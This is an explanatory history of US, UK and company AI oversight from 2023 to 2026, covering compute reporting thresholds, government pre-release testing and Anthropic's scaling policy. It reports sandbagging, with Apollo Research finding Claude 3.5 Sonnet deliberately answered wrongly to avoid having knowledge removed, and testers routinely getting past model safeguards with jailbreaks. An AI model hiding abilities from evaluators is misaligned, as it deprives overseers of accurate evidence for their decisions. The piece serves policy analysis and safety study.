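The general threshold probably covered no model in use when Biden signed the order. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* cited rumours that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold, and expected the rules to cover the next generation of models. O'Reilly's *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* objected that the threshold left existing services such as ChatGPT untouched, and that the order addressed "science-fiction" risks instead of present ones. The first complaint was fair. But O'Reilly also said current models were "orders of magnitude" below the threshold, which was an exaggeration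 if the rumours about GPT-4 were right.

### What the threshold missed

The approximation counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. Some large models are divided into parts, and each token passes through only a few of them. If a trillion-parameter model uses only 100 billion parameters for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and its developer doesn't have to report it. The training does take less computation, but the model may be as capable as one that crossed the threshold.

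Splitting training into separate runs could also make it unclear whether a model had to be reported. The order applied to any *model* trained with more than 10^26 operations, whereas Commerce's later proposal applied to any *training run* above that figure. Suppose a company downloads the 405-billion-parameter model and trains it for another 7 × 10^25 operations. The finished model has taken 1.08 × 10^26 operations, but neither run exceeded 10^26. Commerce counted fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as training. It could have argued that the two runs were one process, but its definition didn't settle this.

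People also disagreed about which way the threshold should move. Mowshowitz thought the government might eventually need to lower it because algorithms keep improving. Commerce expected its updates to limit how many more companies the rules would cover, which suggests raising it. The threshold should rise as leading labs use more compute if the reports are meant to keep watch on only those few labs, but it should fall if they are meant to find every model above a certain level of danger.

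Some thought the reporting threshold was too high from the start. A commenter on Zvi's *On the Executive Order* argued that reporting was so little work that far more developers could do it, and that very few companies trained models above 10^20 operations. That figure can't be right, since a single A100 can perform 10^20 operations in under four days. The argument for a lower threshold is stronger than the figure, because a threshold of 10^25, for example, would have covered GPT-4 without burdening small companies.

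### What researchers hoped would follow

Mowshowitz summed up the reaction among people worried about AI as "cautious optimism". He collected only the reactions that reached him through his usual channels, so his summary reflects the mood of a particular circle. Gary Marcus called the plan a good start that didn't go far enough. Mowshowitz thought anyone who wanted regulation within a few years, or feared extinction from frontier models, should be glad of the order, though he saw it mainly as a foundation for later action.

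The most immediate benefit would be early warning, since a report on a planned training run could reach officials months before the public heard of the model. The duty applied to development as well as release, so reports would also cover models that a lab intended to use only internally. Mowshowitz thought a major goal was to make the most advanced models safe, and that the first step was knowing which ones companies were training.

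Others thought the order's language might matter more than its immediate demands. One commenter on Mowshowitz's companion post found it "a bit unreal" to see official documents discussing floating-point operations. The commenter thought new rules could build on the government's definitions of model weights and compute thresholds, just as fire safety rules for restaurants are easier to write when the law already has a concept of a restaurant. Another commenter said AI governance had so far matched the 98th percentile of what some people had expected, and about the 60th percentile of what the commenter had expected.

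Opponents also expected further regulation. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quoted the investor Paul Graham, who feared that the government would regulate private computing "at an exponential rate". Mowshowitz agreed that the order laid the groundwork for regulating computing power, but defended it because he knew of no other proposal that could plausibly prevent or slow the creation of AGI until it was safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* and wanted to protect open models, were less alarmed because the threshold was well above any open project so far and the order contained no licensing or liability provisions.

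There was good reason to doubt that the foundation would last, since Congress had passed nothing and a new president could cancel the order with a signature. Mowshowitz also worried that people would mistake the order for real action, which might crowd out stronger measures. He supported the order but disliked the repeated use of the Defense Production Act, which a Mercatus Center paper called a "Cold War–era law".

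### The proposed quarterly rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Biden's order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory one-time survey to companies that it believed were developing models covered by the order. Major developers and computing providers had sent their first answers by September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. On 11 September, the bureau proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require regular reporting.

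Under the proposal, a lab planning to begin a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in September would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covered plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions about the training, the security of the weights and the results of any red-team tests. The lab would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. It would have reported every quarter while it had activities to report, then confirmed for seven more quarters that it had none. The rule would have given officials the early warning that researchers wanted, but no power to stop the lab from starting in September, even if its answers alarmed them.

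Companies could have followed the rule with little work. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all the new reporting would take 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, this is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. Biological models would have had a separate survey. The bureau also proposed a slightly different definition of a large cluster, which required a faster network connection but did not require all the machines to be in one data centre.

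The legal argument for the rule rested on the defence industry's need for AI and had little to do with restraining it. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were using AI, so the government needed to know whether suitable models would be available, reliable and secure. The government might also use the reports to decide whether to stimulate the development of more of them. In its announcement, the bureau said the information would be vital for ensuring that models met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the rule contained no such standards. The powers the bureau cited let it demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. A rule allowing officials to refuse a model would have needed a different legal basis, most likely a new law.

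The reports would also have been confidential. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. Outside researchers could not have used the reports to check a lab's claims, and would have had to trust officials to notice a problem and act on it.

### Revocation and the duties that remain

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the rule, and Donald Trump won the presidency less than four weeks later. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version before he took office. On 20 January 2025, his first day, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had lasted less than fifteen months. He did so through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled many of Biden's policies at once and opened with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy. He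 formally notified Congress in March, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

The federal government has not replaced the reporting duty. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before the companies give them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this review is voluntary and that agencies decide which models it covers by testing the models' cyber abilities rather than by measuring compute. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the final order rules out licensing. The administration has nevertheless required Anthropic to suspend access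 to a model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The compulsory duties now come from states and from abroad. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), which require developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state (KPMG, 2026). California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027, with reports going to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). In the EU, developers of the largest models must notify regulators. Officials receive incident reports only after something has gone wrong. Under Biden's order, they would have learned about a training run before it began, and no American law appears to require that now.

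Congress could still create a national duty to report. In July 2026 two Republican representatives, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. It would require incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Later that month Trump and the heads of leading companies agreed on an accord that *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described as leaving the companies to police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that six of the companies have since promised to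 hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

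## November 2023 onward: government testing before release

Biden's order let officials read a company's account of its own tests, but not run tests themselves. Three days after he signed it, governments and companies at the Bletchley Park summit backed a statement on testing. The companies committed to much less than some news outlets suggested when they reported the statement as a deal to examine new models before their release.

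### The Bletchley statement

Britain chaired the session and published the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023) on 2 November 2023. The backers were ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union, and ten companies (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI). They "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for critical risks to national security, safety and society.

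Governments acknowledged an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. They planned to invest in public-sector testing teams, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with other countries where it was safe. Developers remained responsible for testing their own models. No company promised to hand over a model, and nobody specified when testers should receive one, what access they should have, or what should happen if a model did badly.

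The testing statement is separate from the Bletchley Declaration, a general agreement about AI risks that governments had reached the day before. China backed the declaration but not the testing statement.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), went further than the text by announcing a "landmark agreement" to test new models "before they are released". He said that only the companies developing new models had tested their safety until then, and he welcomed their willingness to deepen the access Britain already had. Infosecurity Magazine reported that eight firms had agreed to testing before deployment. Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* described the arrangement as voluntary, though Sunak expected that binding requirements would probably be needed later.

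The companies may have promised more in private. None of them seems to have publicly corrected Sunak, which suggests he had some basis for what he said, but a company also has little to gain from contradicting a prime minister at his own summit. Neither side appears to have published a fuller agreement, so nobody could show that a company had broken a promise by releasing a model untested.

### What researchers hoped testing would do

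Researchers' most immediate hope was that government testing would catch a dangerous model before its release. A lab racing its rivals has a reason, which outside testers lack, not to look too hard for problems that would delay a release. Governments also know things about weapons and cyberattacks that they can't share with most companies. For example, a lab can test whether its model answers questions about pathogens, but may not know which answers would most help someone build a weapon.

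Testing would also create official evidence about how dangerous frontier models were. In 2023, politicians had to rely largely on the companies selling the models and on researchers who already believed in the danger. A finding by a government's own scientists would be harder to dismiss as marketing or alarmism. If those scientists looked carefully and found little danger, their results could also reassure people.

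The more ambitious hope was that governments would move from testing models to having the power to block their release. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested that a regulator might eventually need to approve risky training runs, and Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors wanted governments to have both early access and licensing powers. A testing institute would develop the staff and methods that a licensing agency would need. But legislators would have little reason to give testers a veto if the tests found nothing alarming, and voluntary testing might make a veto seem unnecessary because someone already appeared to be checking.

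### How the two institutes worked

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of its Frontier AI Taskforce, which had an initial budget of £100 million. Ian Hogarth chaired both. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff. The American institute was part of NIST, the standards agency that Biden had told to write guidance on red-team tests. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly directed it, and Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, led its work on safety. Neither country's institute could compel a company to provide a model.

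The value of a test depends heavily on the access the company gives. Testers with ordinary customer access see a model with its safeguards on, so they may learn only that it refuses a dangerous request. Testing a version that doesn't refuse shows what someone could do with the model after getting around those safeguards. Testers who can also train the model further may bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Companies are more reluctant to give deeper access because it increases the risk of leaks and takes more of their engineers' time.

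The institutes used four main methods, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes:

- Question answering: testers gave the model questions with known answers. Another model usually did the marking, and a person checked it.
- Agent tasks: the model used software tools to carry out a task on a virtual computer.
- Qualitative probing: an expert watched the model work and judged its strengths and weaknesses.
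- Red teaming: specialists looked for "jailbreaks", inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse.

In a typical agent task, the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model proposed a command, the software ran it on an isolated machine and returned the result, and the model proposed another. In the American tests of OpenAI's o1, an attempt ended when the model submitted the flag or had produced 100 messages.

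The testers gave each model ten attempts at each task. They reported the average success rate of a single attempt and the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, known as Pass@10. For o1, these figures were 35 and 45 per cent. Pass@10 is usually the better guide to misuse when an attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked, because the attacker can keep trying.

### Who got early access in 2024

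In April 2024, Politico reported that the arrangement Sunak had announced was not working. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that publishes a newsletter on AI risk, wrote in its summary of the report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the British institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had given it early access. Anthropic had recently released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public.

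One commentator wrote that people at the British institute and one of the labs had privately called Politico's article very wrong and said that Google DeepMind was not the only lab sharing models early. They said they couldn't give details because the models were still unreleased. This doesn't refute the article, because the testimony is second-hand and comes from anonymous people with an interest in the matter. But outsiders couldn't tell how much testing was taking place, which weakened the case for treating testing as public evidence.

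The British institute tested a nearly final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and shared the results with its American counterpart. A post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* welcomed this as better than nothing but inferred that the institute had received only very shallow access. Anthropic's documentation described its techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal. If outside testers lacked those techniques, they might miss dangerous abilities that users with more time could later find.

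On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Unlike the Bletchley statement, these agreements were with named companies and covered access to particular models. But they were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and the announcement mentioned no right to delay a release.

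### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

That autumn, the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They had what they called "a limited period" of access to each model before release, but did not give the number of days. They ran separate tests and compared each new model with several older ones. The percentages for o1 come from the technical report and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

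| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best model compared with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

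The 46 per cent figure for o1's apprentice-level hacking comes from the technical report. NIST's shorter summary gives 36 per cent, so one of the two is wrong.

Neither model did much better than the others. On the American hacking test, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of 40 challenges and the best older model solved 14. Sonnet's score of 32.5 per cent has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a difference of one challenge means very little. o1 made the clearest advance, solving every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them could.

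The American institute also gave the upgraded Sonnet multiple-choice questions about practical biology. Without software tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute tested the model's biological abilities too but didn't publish its findings. Secrecy is reasonable when a result might help someone make a weapon, but it prevents the public from using the most worrying tests as evidence.

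The results on safeguards were worse. The American testers got past the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public. The British testers, who also used their own jailbreaks, could routinely get past them. NIST noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other models. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for regulation, called the shortcomings in biology and safeguards alarming.

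Anthropic released the model anyway, which was not necessarily reckless. The published tests found that its safeguards were weak, like those of the hypothetical Heron, but not that it could come close to designing a pandemic pathogen. Good scores on sequence questions do not show that a model could guide someone through making a weapon. The case for delay would have been much stronger if the testers had found both weak safeguards and a dangerous ability of this kind.

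Both companies received the findings before release, but the institutes reported no changes that either company made because of them. The tests may still have had an effect, since the companies might have made small changes without announcing them. The public couldn't have used the findings to influence either release, because the institutes published them four weeks after Anthropic released Sonnet and 13 days after OpenAI released o1.

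The institutes did not regard their work as approval. In their report on Sonnet, they warned readers not to take the results as an indication that the model was safe or suitable for release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They had measured a narrow set of abilities at one point in time, and judging the overall risk would require other information. The tests gave officials practice and some useful measurements, but the institutes never said whether either company should release its model.

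### What a test can miss

Testers who fail to find an ability haven't shown that the model lacks it. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, testers who stop after ten attempts have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of never seeing it succeed. A criminal who can make 50 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

Better prompts and tools can also raise the success rate of each attempt. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that they had adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and that a version better suited to tools might score higher. They had also tested it without all the safeguards planned for the public version, so the scores applied to a somewhat different model from the one OpenAI released.

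The two reports also show how much scores can vary for other reasons. The institutes compared o1 with the same four models they had used in the Sonnet tests. On the British apprentice-level hacking tasks, the best score among those four rose from 36 per cent in the first round to 46 per cent in the second. On the American test of improving machine-learning models, their best score fell from 57 to 49 per cent. Changes in the testers' methods or settings probably explain much of this. With a limit of 40 per cent on the hacking test, a model could have passed in the first round and failed in the second.

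The institutes had partial answers to this problem. They first tried their tests on practice tasks and fixed anything that might be holding the model back. In the Sonnet tests, they adapted their software particularly to Anthropic's models, which made them less likely to underestimate Sonnet. More time and money would also help, since they had spent far less on each task than a person would charge to do it. They also planned to keep testing after release, which can lead a company to restrict an online service but comes too late if the company has already published the weights.

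A positive result is more reliable, because a model that completes a cyberattack in a realistic test clearly has the ability to do so. Tests are therefore better at justifying a restriction than at proving that a model needs none. A regulator could allow for this by acting when a model gets close to a dangerous ability, without waiting for it to succeed reliably, though this would sometimes delay models that would have been harmless.

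Models are harder to test if they behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reported that several models had sandbagged in experiments. For example, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge.

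Those experiments were artificial, and they don't show that any model hid a dangerous ability from the two institutes. But if a model deliberately failed every time, giving it more attempts wouldn't reveal the ability. Testers can read the model's reasoning for signs of holding back, train it on similar tasks to see whether its performance suddenly improves, or make their tests more like real use. Such checks are a good reason to give testers deeper access. They have limits, though, because a model may not write down all of its reasoning, and testers can only train it to show an ability they have thought to look for.

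### Testing in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused its work on crime and national security, leaving aside bias and freedom of speech. In June, the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test models, but the companies still decided whether to give them access. Google DeepMind, the only lab Politico had credited with sharing its models early, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving it to the British institute.

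Mondaq attributes the Trump administration's increased interest in testing to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. This interest led to the voluntary 30-day review under Executive Order 14409. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to be covered. This purpose is much narrower than what researchers had in mind in 2023. A model that was dangerous in biology, or inclined to deceive its developers, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

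The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed the measures it would use or when companies would start using the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. Liu proposed having research centres funded by the government, not by AI companies, check the NSA's work. That would keep the details secret from attackers while giving the public more reason to trust the results.

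British testing covers a wider range of safety and security risks, but it also remains voluntary. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute before release. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model for British testing.

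The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British testers lost access for a few weeks at most, but the episode exposed a weakness in the plan from Bletchley. Britain's institute was respected but had no legal right to the models it was meant to test, most of which came from companies in another country. A foreign government could interrupt its work by asking those companies not to cooperate.

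September's White House accord included voluntary audits, and Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The audits could cover risks that the NSA's cyber tests do not, though much will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether they can publish their findings.

Neither country's testers can legally delay a release, but companies still have reasons to agree to the 30-day review. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that refuse may be less likely to win government contracts or to be chosen as partners for early access to other models.

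The White House has more influence over releases than the order suggests. In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration has also made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models. Researchers in 2023 had hoped that testing would lead to a government power to block releases. The administration now exercises something close to that power, but it does so by pressuring companies directly and has not published criteria for when it will intervene.

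## Company safety policies as drafts for law, up to the Seoul commitments of May 2024

The safety institutes could tell a company that its model had a dangerous capability, but nobody had agreed what the company should then do. Some researchers wanted companies to settle this in advance by publishing a frontier safety policy, which lists the capabilities a company considers dangerous and the protections each one requires. They hoped governments would later turn the best of these policies into law.

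METR, then called ARC Evals, did much to develop and spread the idea. It advised Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of 19 September 2023. A week later, METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a guide for any developer that wanted to write one. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy for help with framing and language.

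An RSP is built from if-then commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, we will have protection Y in place, and will delay if we do not". METR wanted a company to say which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, and what it would do if a model reached them. It also wanted the company to say which protections it was relying on, how it would test for early signs of danger, and how outsiders could tell whether it had kept its commitments.

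METR thought more than one developer could realistically adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare the policies and look for weak points, while the companies learned how to run the tests. Regulators could later borrow the practices that worked and hire the people who had carried them out. METR expected outsiders to seek higher standards than the companies set themselves. It thought the eventual rules should include audits, national regulation and some form of international enforcement, possibly through treaties or sanctions.

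METR wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks and that it did not intend RSPs to replace regulation. It revised that passage on 26 October, a month after publication, because readers worried that it seemed to offer RSPs in place of regulation or an immediate global pause.

### One capability, from test to pause

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels in version 1.0 of its safety policy, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, such as how to build a biological weapon, but was too unreliable to help an attacker much.

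A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic judged a model by what it could do after further training that cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Anyone who stole the weights could almost certainly remove the model's safety training for that price, so a model that refused every dangerous request could still belong at level 3.

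Anthropic promised different protections for possessing such a model and for letting people use it. To possess it, the company needed security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and a state could steal them only at significant expense. Before anyone could use it, even inside the company, world-class experts had to spend dozens of hours on each type of weapon trying and failing to get seriously useful help from the model.

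If a test found warning signs before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would improve the test and revise the policy. If the model was close to level 3, training could not resume until the security was in place. If the model had already passed level 3, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

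The policy included a margin for error. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as extra computing power. It aimed to design each test to give a warning while a model still needed a sixfold increase to reach the danger level. In the worst case, a model would just miss triggering a warning, grow fourfold before the next test, and still be below the danger level by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

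A 1.5-fold margin in effective compute amounts to only about two months of progress if computing power grows fourfold a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of three, for twelvefold growth overall. Better tools and prompts for a finished model could also use up the whole margin, which is partly why Anthropic planned to repeat its tests every three months.

Anthropic made all of these decisions itself. A designated officer reported to the board every quarter, and the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic had set up to help govern the company. A law would have taken the final decision away from the company, which is why METR saw the policy as a first step.

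### Why supporters expected policies to lead to law

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, published in October 2023, Christiano said he expected RSPs to make regulation easier. A published policy would give officials an existing practice to copy or criticise, make it seem more normal for a company to take serious precautions, and train people in procedures that a regulator would need. He took seriously the worry that a company's promise to regulate itself may persuade legislators that they needn't act, and said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder.

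Christiano didn't think companies would do enough by themselves, because some would never adopt a policy, nobody would properly oversee the others, and the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer. He thought a sufficiently competent state would already be regulating. But he admitted that he was no expert on policy and was relying partly on his impression that people who knew more agreed with him.

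He estimated that very good policies, properly carried out, might cut the risk dramatically, perhaps tenfold. He reasoned that clear signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead companies either to manage the danger or to stop. He later told a reader that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development" when he gave this figure, so the estimate assumed government action as well as company policies.

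Karnofsky's case for RSPs was more political. He thought that if companies built very advanced AI soon with their current approach, there was a 10 to 90 per cent chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad. He did not think the world was ready, and he would have had everyone pause immediately if the decision had been his alone. But he knew few people agreed. Some thought the dangers far-fetched, others expected researchers to solve the problems in time, and others cared more about keeping the United States ahead of its rivals.

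People in all of these groups could support a pause that would begin only if tests found a specific danger. Someone who expected no danger would expect no pause, and so would have little to lose by agreeing. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was to establish that some conditions would justify stopping, because people could make the conditions stricter later. He hoped that a broad consensus on this would make well-designed regulation easier to pass.

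He was also less sure about an immediate pause than his view of the risk might suggest, because he expected a campaign for one to achieve only part of what he wanted. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress would probably be good, even if other countries did not join at first. But he thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that were patchily enforced and that the next president might well cancel. Companies could keep improving their chips and algorithms during such a pause, then advance very quickly once it ended.

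Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that RSPs were a way to get a pause. He welcomed the campaign for a pause because it built public support for regulation, but complained that it lacked a coherent policy position. He preferred a plan in which labs would commit to stop scaling up their models at particular levels of capability and to resume only when they had met particular targets for safety and security.

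Like Shevlane and colleagues, Hubinger thought the decision to stop should depend on what a model could do rather than what it was inclined to do. He thought testers could measure ability reliably if they trained the model on the task and engineered the tests carefully, but that deciding when it was safe to resume would be much harder. He presented his plan as one way things could go well, not as a prediction.

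The three men had ties to Anthropic, which would benefit if people accepted a policy that let it keep building models. Hubinger worked there, Christiano had advised on its tests, and Karnofsky was married to its president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties are a reason to check their arguments carefully, but Karnofsky and Christiano had both said publicly that a well-enforced global pause would be safer than what they were promoting.

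### The clause for when rivals rush ahead

A lab that stops at its own limits may fall behind a more reckless one. To address this, METR proposed letting companies write an exception into their policies. A company could continue past its limits if it believed that other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including campaigning intensively for government action. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. It would also keep pressing governments to impose limits on every developer, including itself.

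Anthropic's version was narrower. The company could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help in the defence. Losing customers to a less careful American competitor would not have qualified. Anthropic promised to consult governments first and to make the case publicly as far as possible.

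Critics said these exceptions proved that the policies could not handle competition without government intervention. METR would probably have agreed, since its own exception required a company to demand that intervention. A more serious problem was that a company would use the exception when governments had failed to act, so the promise to stop was weakest when people most needed it. The same problem contributed to version 3 of Anthropic's policy in 2026.

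Competition can also do harm before anyone uses an exception. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether a company's scaling was responsible if it induced someone else to scale irresponsibly. Even a lab that follows its own policy perfectly may push its rivals to spend more and test less by releasing an impressive model.

### The case against the policies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who feared extinction as much as Karnofsky did. They accused the labs of safety-washing, or using the language of safety to make a dangerous activity look acceptable. They particularly objected to the word "responsible". One critic had heard several experts put the chance of a catastrophe from level 3 systems at 1 per cent, and thought "catastrophic scaling" would be a more honest name than "responsible scaling".

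Christiano partly agreed. He thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction was not being responsible, and said the name might be wrong. OpenAI had already named its own version a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", but it gave a different reason, which was that a model's abilities can increase dramatically without much increase in scale.

Critics also objected that the policies, whatever they were called, put the burden of proof in the wrong place. They wanted a lab to show that a model was safe before building it, and thought RSPs allowed a lab to carry on until somebody showed that a model was dangerous. One defender replied that making labs test their models did put the burden on them, and that a good policy would require a strong safety argument before each risky step. He thought Anthropic's tests kept the risk below 1 per cent for the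 time being, but accepted that this kind of argument would eventually fail, for example when models learned to do badly on tests deliberately.

People also disagreed about whether Anthropic had promised to pause at all. A sceptic argued that nothing a level 3 model did could force a long pause, because the conditions for continuing to train it were a checklist of security measures that the company could complete whenever it chose to spend the money. A defender of the policy replied that Anthropic had to finish those measures before training such a model, and would have to wait if they were late. He conceded that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause, and that much depended on how Anthropic later defined level 4. They set up a prediction market on whether a security-related pause would happen.

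The sceptic was closer to the truth about the first version of Anthropic's safety policy. It did require the company to wait, but only for problems the company already knew how to fix. Anthropic left the difficult case, a model whose behaviour nobody knew how to make safe, to a later version that it would write itself.

Another objection was that RSPs would waste time. Their supporters often said that the first versions were weak but would improve. One critic asked for evidence that any industry had raised its voluntary standards much over five years. Aviation had become safer, the critic wrote, but over decades and after repeated crashes. The critic argued that supporters of RSPs should say so if they were counting on accidents to produce better rules, or on having decades to improve them.

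Critics also feared that the policies would displace the demand for an immediate halt. One group wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards AGI should already have stopped, yet were far more vocal in support of RSPs, and that this would mislead politicians about what they thought was necessary. A commenter likewise objected to presenting RSPs as a compromise, arguing that if someone wants to kill you, you don't negotiate over how many limbs they may take.

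Karnofsky replied openly that he would prefer a pause, which several critics welcomed. He also argued that the danger of displacement was small. If the public demanded strong regulation, he said, politicians would treat the industry's standards as a minimum. If it did not, industry standards that included conditional pauses would be much better than nothing. He thought it wrong to oppose an improvement because people might mistake it for a solution. A critic answered that a policy people mistook for a solution was not an improvement, since companies would then concentrate on passing tests that might not measure the real danger.

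It is hard to show that the policies displaced legislation. Licensing had stalled in the Senate by late 2023, and the toughest American proposal came later, in California in 2024. Karnofsky's argument had a different weakness, which was that he assumed companies would keep conditional pauses in their standards once they had accepted them. He said little about what might happen if political support remained weak and companies became less willing to promise to stop.

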